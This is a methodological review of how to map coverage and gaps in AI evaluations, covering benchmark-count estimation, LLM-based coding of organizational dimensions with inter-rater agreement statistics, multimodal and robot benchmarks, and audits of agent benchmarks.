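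The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so an evaluation found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the other team. This is usually false, because both teams tend to find the well-known benchmarks. Suppose there are 300 evaluations, 100 well known and 200 obscure. The first team finds 80% of the well-known ones and 20% of the obscure ones, or 80 + 40 = 120. The second finds 70% and 10%, or 70 + 20 = 90. If the searches are independent within each group, the teams will have about 56 + 4 = 60 in common. These are the same numbers as before, but 150 evaluations are missing instead of 30.

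The estimate can also be too high. If one team reads conference papers and the other reads company blogs, their lists will have little in common. The overlap will also be too small if the teams fail to recognize shared evaluations because the names differ. Missing ten of them lowers the overlap to 50 and raises the estimate to 216.

The assumption can fail badly, as it does in the sample that Barres and colleagues collected. Their counts imply that 58 benchmarks appeared both in the two industry indexes they used (106 benchmarks) and in their model-card group (166). The formula then gives a total of about 303, fewer than the 522 they had already found. Only 13 of their 321 conference papers appeared in either of the other groups, which together held 214 benchmarks. That comparison gives about 5,300, which is still lower than the 6,181 benchmark papers their classifier had found at the conferences.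 The same famous tests tend to appear in both indexes and model cards, while award committees evidently choose different ones.

None of this helps much with an empty cell, where both searches found nothing and the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0. In the example with 300 evaluations, there is a 72% chance that both teams miss an obscure one (0.8 × 0.9), so a cell whose only test is obscure would usually look empty. Before calling such a cell a gap, it is worth searching separately for that topic and asking a few specialists.

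### Evaluations that nobody has published

Public searches can't find tests that their owners keep private, so the estimate of 180 excludes them. Baack and colleagues regard the benchmarks in announcements as a curated subset of what companies run internally. Barres and colleagues excluded internal evaluations with no public description. Government institutes that test models for security risks also keep some of their work confidential.

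Owners have particular reasons for keeping some tests secret. Publishing detailed questions about making a pathogen could help somebody make one, and public questions can end up in a model's training data. A company may also not want competitors to see how it tests a new product. The missing tests are therefore likely to be concentrated in dangerous capabilities and commercial uses, so a map based on public sources will tend to exaggerate the gaps there rather than undercount tests evenly.

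Reviewers can account for some unreleased tests by recording those that developers describe. These belong in a separate column, since outsiders can't check what they measure. Suppose 20 of 50 risks have a public test and another 8 have only a described one. Then public coverage is 40%, and at least 56% of the risks have had some testing, if the descriptions are accurate. Reviewers could also ask companies and institutes which risks they test for, without asking to see the questions. They would need to treat the answers with some caution, because organizations that test very little have the least reason to reply.

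## Coding what each evaluation measures, with organizational work as the example

After a merger, a human resources employee has to work out the service dates of a group of staff, the dates from which the company counts their years of employment. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and people who have since left. Some of these sources contradict each other, some of the information is confidential, and there is a deadline, so it matters whom the employee asks first.

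Barres and colleagues use this example to separate two kinds of difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains once somebody has the goal, the information and permission to act. Organizational difficulty comes from having to get those things from other people. A task can have a lot of one and little of the other. An engineering problem with a complete specification may be very hard but involve nobody else. A nurse can give a routine dose in a minute, but first has to wait for a physician to order it and a pharmacist to check it.

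To find out how many benchmarks test the second kind, someone has to read about each one and decide whether it counts. This is called coding, and the written rules for it are the *codebook*. Barres and colleagues published their definitions and prompts in full, so their study is a good one to follow closely.

### The sample and the codebook

The sample is the 522 prominent benchmarks, drawn from two industry indexes (106), conference papers that won an award or a prominent slot (321) and model cards (166). These figures add up to more than 522 because some benchmarks came from more than one source.

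The reference list has six dimensions, taken from research on how organizations work. Most of the effort in a codebook goes into borderline cases, so for each dimension the table also gives an example that the rules exclude. The merger examples extend the original one.

| Dimension | What it could look like after the merger | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | Payroll needs the dates before it can start, and its questions may reopen them | Helper agents that the AI creates itself |
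| Information structure | The consultant and the handbook give different dates | A large pile of documents that the agent can read alone |
| Authority structure | Only the head of department may release a confidential file | A written policy that merely describes the task |
| Temporal structure | The consultant takes three days to reply, and the deadline is Friday | A limit on computing time for the test |
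| Incentive structure | Former employees gain from an earlier date | The benchmark's own score |
| Environmental dynamism | Lawyers amend the merger agreement halfway through | Changes that the agent itself causes |

These exclusions affect the results. Many benchmarks supply the agent with files, so counting those files as scattered information would probably show much better coverage. Excluding them is reasonable because reading a supplied file doesn't depend on anyone else, but another team could have decided differently.

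### Mention, claim and measure

Coders also need to know how much evidence to require, and Barres and colleagues distinguish three levels. A paper *mentions* a dimension if it discusses it anywhere, even in the introduction or the limitations. It *claims* the dimension if the developers say that it is part of their own benchmark's tasks, environment or grading. It *measures* the dimension if it reports a result that isolates it, such as a separate score, an experiment that varies the dimension, or an analysis that attributes particular failures to it.

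A paper mentions authority if it opens by remarking that employees often need a manager's signature. The developers can claim that their evaluation covers authority if the agent can't complete a purchase until a simulated manager approves it. They measure authority if they also report how often the agent tried to go ahead without asking.

The gap between claims and measures is a rough count of the conditions that a task includes but nobody scores separately. A yes-or-no code would hide these conditions. Some reviewers use a numerical scale instead, such as 0 to 3 for developers' reports, but named levels make it clearer what the coder had to find.

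### A language model as the coder

Claude Opus 5.5 did all the coding. It received the full text of each paper with the definitions, and answered the mention, claim and measure questions for every dimension. A claim counted only if the model named the form the dimension took or explained why the definition applied anyway. Authority, for instance, can be formal (the right to decide that comes with a position or contract) or real (effective control, often because somebody knows more than the boss).

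Every yes also needed a word-for-word quotation of at most forty words. The researchers then searched the paper for each quotation and deleted the code if they could not find it.

This rule takes little effort to apply and catches invented evidence, but it does not establish that the quotation supports the code. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm, got the top level for information structure because of a sentence about low scores on tasks that use the company's chat program. TheAgentCompany interprets those scores as a sign that models lack communication skills. The scores do not isolate the effect of scattered information, so a stricter coder might have assigned only the lower level, "claim".

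The rule also can only correct a false yes. A no requires no quotation, so the rule doesn't catch a relevant sentence that the model missed.

### What the coding found

Of the 522 prominent benchmarks, 60% mention at least one dimension, 23% claim at least one and 16% measure at least one. About half of those that claim any dimension claim only one. Interpreting a score depends on the claims and measurements, and coverage at those two levels is poor. A reviewer who counted only mentions could still truthfully report that most prominent benchmarks address organizational conditions.

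| Dimension claimed | Prominent benchmarks (522) | Organizational and game-based benchmarks (523) |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | 19 (4%) | 165 (32%) |
| Information structure | 66 (13%) | 272 (52%) |
| Authority structure | 27 (5%) | 86 (16%) |
| Temporal structure | 34 (7%) | 176 (34%) |
| Incentive structure | 44 (8%) | 194 (37%) |
| Environmental dynamism | 45 (9%) | 179 (34%) |
| At least one | 118 (23%) | 402 (77%) |

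Information structure is the best-covered row, but its coverage is narrower than it looks. Of the 66 benchmarks presented as covering it, 25 require the agent to reconcile conflicting sources it already has. Only four involve knowledge held by colleagues, which is the main difficulty in the merger example. Two include tacit knowledge, which people can't readily put into words. All 27 benchmarks with authority structure involve formal authority, most often as a written policy for the agent to follow.

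Evaluations that use realistic tasks do not necessarily cover organizational work either. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use real professional tasks, but neither claims to measure any of the six dimensions, because the agent works alone and is given the materials it needs.

Coverage is improving. Only 1 of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 claims to measure a dimension, compared with 42 of the 129 (33%) from 2026. Barres and colleagues attribute part of the rise to the indexes, which now favor tests of agents. Sampling may also contribute. The conference papers start in 2023, so the older benchmarks must have come mainly from indexes and model cards, and are the ones people still used years later.

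### Do the missing tests exist?

The last column of the table covers the second, more inclusive sample, which has 523 conference benchmarks that seemed organizational or were built on games. Games count because they also involve other players with their own interests. Of these benchmarks, 77% are claimed to measure at least one dimension.

The 77% is expected because the model selected these papers for looking organizational. The more important findings are that there are 402 such benchmarks and that only 48 of the 523 also appear in the prominent sample.

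At conferences, organizational and game-based benchmarks seem to get slightly more recognition than others do. The classifier labelled 582 of 6,181 conference benchmark papers (9%) as organizational or game-based, compared with 42 of the 321 conference papers in the prominent sample (13%). Few benchmarks of any kind become prominent, so a small number of prominent organizational and game-based ones doesn't mean the field is ignoring them.

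The second sample also helps identify tests that really are missing. Colleagues or other members of an organization hold the necessary knowledge in only 19 of its 272 benchmarks with information structure, and real authority appears in only four of the 523. Authority is claimed for only two of the 135 purely game-based benchmarks. A funder who wants agents tested on informal power or on getting facts out of a colleague would probably have to pay for a new test. For conflicting interests, which 143 benchmarks in the second sample include, it makes more sense to start with existing tests.

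### Papers, not test environments

The model coded only the papers, not the tasks, software environments or grading code, which many developers do not release. The count may be too low if a benchmark checks for approvals but its paper omits this. It could also be too high if developers overstate what their tasks test.

Barres and colleagues had this problem when they tried to code finer details, such as whether the environment provides a way to coordinate, like a shared schedule. Across 235 claimed dimensions, the papers described such a mechanism in 84 cases, ruled it out in 8, and did not mention one in the other 143. Counting those 143 as absent would have produced a map with 151 gaps instead of 8. They treat this part of their results as exploratory, which seems right.

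### Who did the coding

Two of the four authors, Victor Barres and Aden Barton, work for Mercor, a company that sells expert knowledge for training and evaluating AI models. Most of its work so far has been for the leading AI developers. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company now wants to sell to businesses in every industry and that it builds a custom benchmark for each of these customers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor co-founder Foody (2026) writes that the company bases such evaluations on the customer's actual workflows. According to Riley, the other chief executive, Adarsh Hiremath, argues that a model can do well on public benchmarks and still fail on a particular firm's systems and policies.

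That is very close to the study's conclusion, so Mercor benefits if readers believe it. The counts could still be right, but this is a good reason for someone without a financial interest in the result to repeat the coding, starting with the rules that exclude the most benchmarks.

Barres is also the first author of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in the sample. The study uses it as an example of the top level for task interdependence because its developers found that success dropped by 18% for one model and 25% for another when the agent had to guide a user instead of working alone. The researchers disclose the connection and say the benchmark went through the same automatic procedure as the rest. The example is fair, but the researchers also wrote the definitions and refined them by reading the model's output on cases like this.

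### Would another coder agree?

The usual check is double coding, in which two coders work on the same material without seeing each other's answers. The simplest result to report is the percentage of answers on which they agree, but some of that agreement is luck. *Kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance.

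Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example with 20 recordings of babies' heart rates. One obstetrician called 6 of them abnormal and another called 9 abnormal, and they agreed on 17, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. If both had guessed at random but kept the same rates of abnormal calls, they would have agreed on "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of the time and on "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385 of the time. These sum to a *p*ₑ of 0.52, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

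Barres and colleagues report no comparison with human coders. They did run the model again on 40 benchmarks with identical settings, and the two runs agreed on 94% of claim codes. That sounds excellent, but most codes are "no". In the prominent sample there are 235 claims out of 522 × 6 = 3,132 possible ones, or 7.5%. If the 40 benchmarks were typical of that sample, and the 94% includes agreement on "no", then 1,000 codes would look like this:

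| | Second run: yes | Second run: no |
|---|---|---|
| First run: yes | 45 | 30 |
| First run: no | 30 | 895 |

Chance agreement is 0.075² + 0.925² = 0.86, which makes kappa about 0.57. Each run has 75 yes codes, but the two runs share only 45, so 40% of the yes codes in one run would be missing from the other. The totals could still be about right because the errors cancel out, but the code for any single benchmark would be unreliable.

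This estimate may be too harsh. The paper does not specify which benchmarks the researchers reran. If the 40 came from both samples together, where about 21% of codes are claims, kappa would be about 0.82 and 86% of claims would reappear. A table like the one above would have settled which estimate is right.

Kappa can also be near zero when raters agree on most items. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical benchmark in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4%. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is −0.011. This low value reflects a real problem, because the raters hardly ever rejected the same items. Each rejected 5% of the items, and the figures imply that both rejected only about 0.2% of all items. *BanTMedQA* instead treats the low value as a known paradox of kappa when one answer dominates, and also reports an alternative statistic of 0.894.

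The developers sensibly kept only the items that both raters approved. Someone drawing a gap map can't do that, because the rare answer is usually the one that matters. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend looking at agreement on each answer separately. In the example with 1,000 codes, agreement on "yes" is 2 × 45 / (75 + 75) = 60%, which is easier to interpret than either 94% or 0.57.

### Consistent mistakes

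Running a model twice shows whether its answers are stable. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) reports that some variation remains even at the most predictable settings, partly because of how servers schedule the work. But a model that misunderstands a rule will probably misunderstand it both times, so the two runs will agree, and only a comparison with somebody else's answers can reveal the error.

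The coding rule may also be at fault. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook that sorts statements about European summits by whether politicians claim credit, share it or shift blame. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had presumably settled many hard cases in conversation and never written the answers down. A language model, like the independent coders, has only the written codebook to work from.

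Tai and Li therefore propose reading five to ten cases of each common type of disagreement and asking which label was right. The model may have ignored a clear rule, the human label may be wrong, the rule may be vague, or the codebook may not settle the question, in which case fixing it would mean changing the concept. They rewrite only the vague rules, then test the new wording on documents they did not use for the diagnosis. In both codebooks they tried, the targeted errors became less common. Barres and colleagues also improved their definitions by reading the output, but they report no test on fresh benchmarks, so it is hard to know how well the final wording works beyond the cases they read.

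People can also check a sample of the model's answers. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, which maps agent benchmarks to US occupations. Two people reviewed 90 examples, and agreement with the model was about 90%. This check is much more useful than running the same model again, but 90 examples provide little evidence about a category that appears once in a thousand.

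### Why rare categories are fragile

Suppose a model codes 200,000 test questions for whether the agent has to obtain an approval, and wrongly marks 0.1% of the questions that don't require one. If none of the questions requires an approval, the map will still show about 200 that do, despite the low error rate. Studies that code individual questions, as *Bench-2-CoP* did, are the most vulnerable to these false positives.

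Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, face the same problem at Pinterest, where they estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. Let θ be the true share of items in a category, *r* the share of those that the coder finds, and *f* the share of other items that the coder includes by mistake. The measured share is then

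*m* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

With 200 genuine questions among the 200,000, θ is 0.1%. A coder with an *r* of 90% and an *f* of 0.1% finds 180 of them and adds about 200 false ones. More than half of the resulting 380 hits are wrong, and the category looks almost twice as large as it is. Missing genuine questions does much less damage, because a coder can miss at most 200.

If *r* and *f* are known, the formula can be turned around:

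θ = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which is 0.1% again. But *f* has to be known very precisely. Even if a coder makes no false positives on 1,000 test questions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 600 false hits.

For a gap map, having a person read the hits is usually easier. Reading 380 questions takes a day or two, and reading the two benchmarks that supposedly include tacit knowledge takes an hour. Both benchmarks could be mistakes if the model had a false-positive rate of just 0.4%. The person should also read a random sample of the items coded no, because the hits don't show what the model missed.

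In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o code more than 3,000 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation discussed whether projects had succeeded. GPT-4o had done well on a test set of 120 emails, but when a researcher audited 60 of its positive answers for each of six codes, between 8% and 54% were wrong for each code. The gap arose partly because the team had deliberately filled the test set with positive cases. GPT-4o is old now and newer models should make fewer mistakes, but a test set like this will make any coder look more accurate than it is.

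A common error in coding the emails was to mistake a debate about a criterion for the use of that criterion. If an email argued over whether a policy required something, the model might record it as judging the project by that policy. The same error could occur with a benchmark paper that explains at length why approvals matter, if the model treats that discussion as a claim that the benchmark measures them.

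Dunivin and colleagues got better results by having the model reread each positive answer with a list of known errors. The two worst codes rose from 0.52 and 0.55 to 0.69 and 0.79 on F1, a score that combines false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. Rereading adds little work when positives are rare.

### Counting benchmarks or counting questions

Barres and colleagues count each benchmark once, regardless of how many tasks it has or how few of them involve the dimension in question. TheAgentCompany has 175 tasks, and the quotation that supports its code for incentives describes one of them, in which the agent persuades a simulated colleague to ask for less. In the table, TheAgentCompany counts as much as a benchmark that consists entirely of negotiation.

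Counting tasks avoids this but lets a few large benchmarks dominate. Wang and colleagues collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. Three of them (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) contain 68% of the tasks, so whatever those three test would look well covered. A benchmark's size is also a poor guide to its breadth. WebShop's 12,251 tasks, all about online shopping, touch 8.7% of the work domains on the reference list, while GDPval's 220 tasks touch 47.8%.

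How well tested an area looks can depend on the unit counted. Wang and colleagues found that legal work accounts for only 0.3% of benchmark examples, which makes it look almost untested. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses the same US government database of occupations and a similar method, but counts a work task as covered once at least five test prompts match it. On that map, 5 of the 7 legal occupations have some coverage, the second-highest share among the job families it lists first. The two catalogues contain different benchmarks, which explains part of the difference. But both results can be true, because a few dozen legal prompts are enough to cover several occupations and would be a very small share of examples alongside thousands of programming tasks.

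Mercor reports that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. That figure also depends on the threshold of five prompts, since a task with four good prompts counts as one of these. The map draws on only 29 benchmarks, and the company warns that an incomplete list makes coverage look worse than it is.

Counting benchmarks is better for finding out whether several teams have tried to test something, since one team's mistake won't fill the whole cell. Counting questions better shows how much a model's score depends on the subject. Reviewers who have coded individual questions can easily publish both counts, along with the share that comes from the largest benchmark. Wang and colleagues compromised by drawing tasks from each large benchmark until new ones stopped adding much coverage. This left 10,288 tasks and cut the share from the three largest benchmarks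 from 68% to 14%.

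## Coverage of images, audio, video and the physical world

In 2023, three quarters of the evaluations in Google DeepMind's catalogue targeted text, and none covered video. Reviews from 2026 use other catalogues, so no single newer figure is directly comparable. They suggest that evaluations have largely stopped concentrating on text inputs, but have moved away from text outputs much less.

Reviews often use "multimodal" for three kinds of test without distinguishing them. Some tests require the model to take in something other than text, some evaluate the sound, pictures or movement it produces, and some check for harm that arises only when several inputs combine. A voice assistant could go through dozens of tests of the first kind without anybody listening to its voice.

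### Images and sound as input

Image understanding is now one of the most heavily tested areas. RepBench has a large family of multimodal categories. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* draws on a catalogue of 452 benchmarks, and at least ten of the 87 assigned to analyzing data use images. Some of this coverage is duplication, since MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, is listed four times under slightly different names. Even so, a gap map with a single "multimodal" row would show no gap, because image benchmarks alone would fill it.

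Models can sometimes answer a question that includes a picture without looking at the picture. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MMMU-Pro, a later version of MMMU, leaves out questions that a model could answer from the text alone. Audio tests have the same problem. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 examples in which the words point to one answer and the sound of the voice points to another. Models often choose the answer that the words point to.

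Tests with audio input have multiplied. Luo and colleagues list 67 benchmarks: 3 from 2024, 36 from 2025 and 28 from the first half of 2026. Their table marks 14 as covering safety, but the survey is about trustworthiness, so it probably includes a larger share of safety tests than of other tests. The table's categories may also be unreliable. AGL1K tests whether a model can work out where a recording was made, and the table counts it towards fairness, but the text discusses it as a threat to privacy.

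Developers report much less safety testing than this list would allow. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models. The documentation for 11 models described a safety evaluation and named the languages, and for three more it mentioned safety without naming any. Only 8% of the 38 had reported testing in languages other than English.

Savoldi and colleagues tested eight models with harmful requests that combined text with recorded speech or background noise. In English, 5.1% of responses were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the four other languages. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate, 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its responses were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. A test that measured only the unsafe rate would have counted those misunderstandings as safe responses.

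### Judging sounds, videos and objects

*Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (2025), a taxonomy of speech tests, separates VoiceBench, which has spoken questions and written answers, from VoxEval, in which the model also answers aloud. VoxEval takes its questions from MMLU and checks whether the spoken answer is correct, so a model could get full marks even if its tone of voice was inappropriate. A few tests, such as S2S-Arena, do judge the manner of speaking. On S2S-Arena, models did worse at producing the right tone than at recognizing it.

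The safety of generated sound has had even less attention. *AudioGuard* (2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 10,000 labelled recordings in 17 languages. It notes that earlier datasets often failed to cover both input and output, or left out harmful sounds other than speech.

In the broadest review of output, *Agentic Artifact Creation*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) looked at agents that build posters, soundtracks, 3D scenes, computer games and other artifacts in steps, revising them as they go. As of 20 August 2026, they had found 230 such systems but only 29 benchmarks. Dedicated benchmarks were most developed for flat visual work, such as charts and slides, and for software, games and other products that people can run. They were sparse for audio, video and spatial work.

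Wang and colleagues had to include some tests that were released with a particular system to show three for each kind of work. Two of their three audio tests, LVAS-Bench and MA-Bench, were released this way, so the people who built the agent also chose how to grade it.

The shortage applies to agents of this kind, not to AI-generated video in general. The review excludes models that produce a clip in one go, so it leaves out tests like WorldModelBench, which scores generated video for physical plausibility. There may also be few tests because there are few agents to test. The review's category for spoken audio, for example, contains no systems. Outsiders can't fully check the review's search because the team did not keep its database queries or the number of results from each source.

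### Harm that comes from a combination

A photo of two cleaning products and the question "Can I use these together?" are each harmless alone, but a wrong answer could get someone poisoned. A filter that checks the photo and the question separately would let both through.

Existing tests differ in whether the danger comes from the text, the image or the combination. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts several of them by whether the text and the image are safe on their own. In MM-SafetyBench, the image usually carries the harmful intent. In FigStep, the image contains a forbidden instruction as written text. Only SIUO is devoted to cases like the cleaning products, where each part is safe but the combination is not. If reviewers code all three as "image and text", their map will not show this difference.

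*CSR-Bench* (2026) concludes that existing datasets give very limited coverage to harm that is revealed only when inputs are combined. Some of its own cases are openly harmful questions that a language model rewrote to look innocent. This is an easy way to fill the gap, but the resulting questions may not resemble what people ask in practice.

Similar tests now exist for generated video with sound. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) separates requests by whether all, some or none of their inputs are harmful on their own. One of its methods splits a harmful event into harmless fragments that reveal the intent only when combined in order.

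### Agents that see and act

Chen and colleagues collected 64 benchmarks up to 8 September 2026. Ten test agents that combine multimodal reasoning with physical action, 23 test other multimodal agents and models, and 31 test robots. The reviewers divided what an agent does into five functions and gave each benchmark one of three labels per function:

- *Explicit* means that a dedicated task, score, comparison or signal provides evidence about that function.
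- *Implicit* means that the task requires the function, but it only shows up in the overall result.
- *Not evaluated* means that the task does not require it.

The table counts the explicit labels, with a robot clearing a dinner table as the example.

| Function | Example | Physical agents that reason (10) | Other multimodal agents (23) | Robots (31) | All (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Finding the glass behind the jug | 7 | 10 | 10 | 27 |
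| Anticipate | Predicting that moving the jug will tip the glass | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Plan | Deciding to take the glass first | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Act | Lifting the glass | 10 | 16 | 29 | 55 |
| Verify | Judging whether the table is clear | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Testing Act takes little more than a record of what happened, because anyone can see whether a robot lifted a glass. Anticipate counts as explicit only if the agent predicts an action's effects and the benchmark scores the prediction. Verify counts as explicit only if the agent itself has to judge whether it succeeded, so a simulator that checks the result does not qualify. Most benchmarks have some external check, so their developers have little need for the agent's own judgment.

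The five benchmarks for Anticipate all score predictions of future events, often in the form of generated video. None of them has the model then compare several predictions, act on one and update it afterwards, and none explicitly tests Verify.

Chen and colleagues apply a looser standard to Act than to the other functions. For robots, they accept an overall success rate as explicit evidence of Act, although they acknowledge that it mixes errors of movement with errors of perception and planning. They count the same success rate as only implicit evidence of Plan. Under the stricter standard, the total for Act would be lower than 55, perhaps much lower, since only 15 of the 64 benchmarks include a measure that ties performance to a particular capability. The totals for Anticipate and Verify would still be 5 and 3.

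Developers could test Verify in existing tasks by asking the agent whether it succeeded, and only then revealing the result of the external check. They could then report how often the agent calls a failure a success, one of the measures that Chen and colleagues recommend.

### Physical work

In the mapping of 452 benchmarks, 17 of the 41 work activities on the US Department of Labor's list had no benchmark in June 2026. Most of the 17 are physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, staffing and coaching.

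Much of this gap arises because all 452 benchmarks come from LLM Stats, a website that collects the scores of language models and so was unlikely to include robot tests. Chen and colleagues found 31 benchmarks for robots, many of which involve picking up and moving things. Resolving conflicts is also among the 17, although many of the benchmarks that Barres and colleagues coded involve conflicting interests.

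Some of the other 24 activities look better covered than they are. "Assisting and caring for others" has 21 benchmarks, but nine are versions of MMLU and four are the duplicate entries for MMMU. One tests translation, and WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Only HealthBench and its harder version are mainly about health.

Researchers now also test general-purpose language models on robot tasks. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh et al., 2026) compared 44 systems for controlling robot arms on four simulated benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra came sixth without any robot training. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 65% on RoboDojo, the hardest of the four, while the best specialized system scored 42%. Any new catalogue of language-model tests should therefore include robot tasks.

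Yang and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the best system succeeds at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. The other three benchmarks are already saturated by this definition, and the parts that were hard at release took only 7 to 21 months to saturate. This is a low bar for a robot that handles glassware. The best average score on the harder version of RoboTwin 2.0, which counts as saturated, is 76%.

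Safety tests are much rarer. Going by the task descriptions, only three of the 41 benchmarks for robots and physical agents in Chen and colleagues' collection are mainly about safety: Safety-Gymnasium, SafeManip and IS-Bench.

### Why physical tests lag behind

Of those 41 benchmarks, 26 run only in simulation, 7 use only real robots and 8 use both. Real robots cost money, and each attempt takes time. Yang and colleagues had results from 395,092 simulated trials. Running that many on one real robot, at a minute per trial and with no breaks, would take nine months, and somebody would have to put the objects back each time. Sharing the work across institutions helps. RoboArena spreads its comparisons over seven institutions and has collected more than 600 real episodes.

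*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that robotics papers typically run only 10 to 20 real-world trials per condition and give no confidence interval. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tests GPT-6 Astra on matching simulated and real tasks, runs only three trials per task in each setting. A system that succeeds half the time would pass all three one time in eight.

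Scoring is another obstacle. *LLM4Robot-Bench* checks success automatically in simulation, but somebody has to judge its real trials from video afterwards. Teams also define success differently. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands that learn. Ninety-eight stated what counted as success, and no two used the same criterion. One required the hand to hold an object for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation. Only 70 papers reported how many trials a success rate was based on.

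Savoldi and colleagues needed 52 volunteers to write and record requests for their speech test, and only half agreed to let the team publish their data. For scoring, the team used a language model that read transcripts of the spoken requests, because models still judge audio poorly. Transcripts leave out tone of voice, which is one reason to test speech separately.

Simulators avoid most of the labor, but they approximate contact between objects. A simulated finger can sink slightly into a cup it should only touch, so a grip that works in simulation may fail on a real cup.

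*Physical AI* (2026) reports that RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones, but points out that offering both does not by itself measure how well skills transfer from one to the other. Measuring transfer requires running the same policy (the program that controls a robot) on the same task in both settings. *X2Real* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated trials with a small number of these paired runs. In the simplest version of this idea, if a robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated trials, and in 50 paired trials the real robot does 10 percentage points worse than the simulated one, the estimate for the real world is 70%. The 50 pairs still limit the estimate's precision, but they cost much less than 10,000 real trials.

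## Coverage of conversations, agents and long tasks

Tests of AI agents have multiplied since Google DeepMind's second catalogue closed in December 2023. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. They cite only three of these with a date of 2023 or earlier, although a few others, such as WebArena, were already online in 2023. Many of the remaining gaps are in behavior that these benchmarks involve but don't score. A gap map with a single row for agents wouldn't show these gaps, because that row would now look well filled.

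### What each kind of test can reveal

The simplest way for an airline to test an assistant is to ask it a single question, such as how much luggage a ticket to Oslo includes, and mark the answer right or wrong.

In a conversation of many turns, the passenger might mention a wheelchair in the second message, change the date in the fifth and insist in the ninth that the fee is wrong. The test can now show whether the model's replies account for the wheelchair, use the new date and still give the correct fee after the passenger disputes it.

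An agentic task gives the assistant tools, such as access to the booking system. The assistant can then cancel the wrong ticket, pay without permission or book the same seat twice. A passenger can ignore a wrong answer but may not be able to recover a cancelled ticket.

A long-horizon task might be rebooking an orchestra of 80 people after a storm. Every change affects other bookings, and a mistake on the first morning may not show up until two days later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls a task long-horizon when the result depends on keeping track of the situation, on steps that build on each other, or on recovering from problems.

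That definition sets no minimum number of steps, because tasks can be long in different ways. Vending-Bench runs use more than 20 million tokens (word fragments) on simple decisions, while another benchmark, RE-Bench, allows up to eight hours. In the paper's main example, an agent takes 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, change anything outside. Failed attempts can also inflate an agent's step count, so a task that needs 20 operations may take 80.

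### Six decisions that a success rate hides

*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) audits 15 agent benchmarks to find which parts of an agent's behavior they score. It starts from six decisions an agent may have to make.

| Decision | When it is right | Example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | The task is clear, permitted and safe | Archive a particular email | Asking needless questions |
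| Ask | An important detail is missing | "Reschedule the meeting", when there are two | Picking one |
| Refuse | The request is harmful or beyond the agent's authority | Copy passwords from a shared drive | Treating it as routine |
| Stop | The task is finished or impossible | Rename a file that already has the new name | Carrying on |
| Confirm | The action is sensitive or irreversible | Delete a billing profile | Going ahead without approval |
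| Recover | Something has gone wrong | An upload fails halfway | Continuing as if it had worked |

These decisions form the first of six axes. A benchmark gets a 2 on an axis if it scores or labels that behavior directly, a 1 if its tasks only involve the behavior, and a 0 if it does neither. The scores in the audit's matrix add up as follows.

| Axis | Strong (2) | Partial (1) | Absent (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
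| Control decisions (the six above) | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Diagnosis of where a run went wrong | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Tool use | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Memory and state | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Twelve of the 15 benchmarks involve control decisions but don't score them, so developers could often start scoring them by adding a check to existing tasks.

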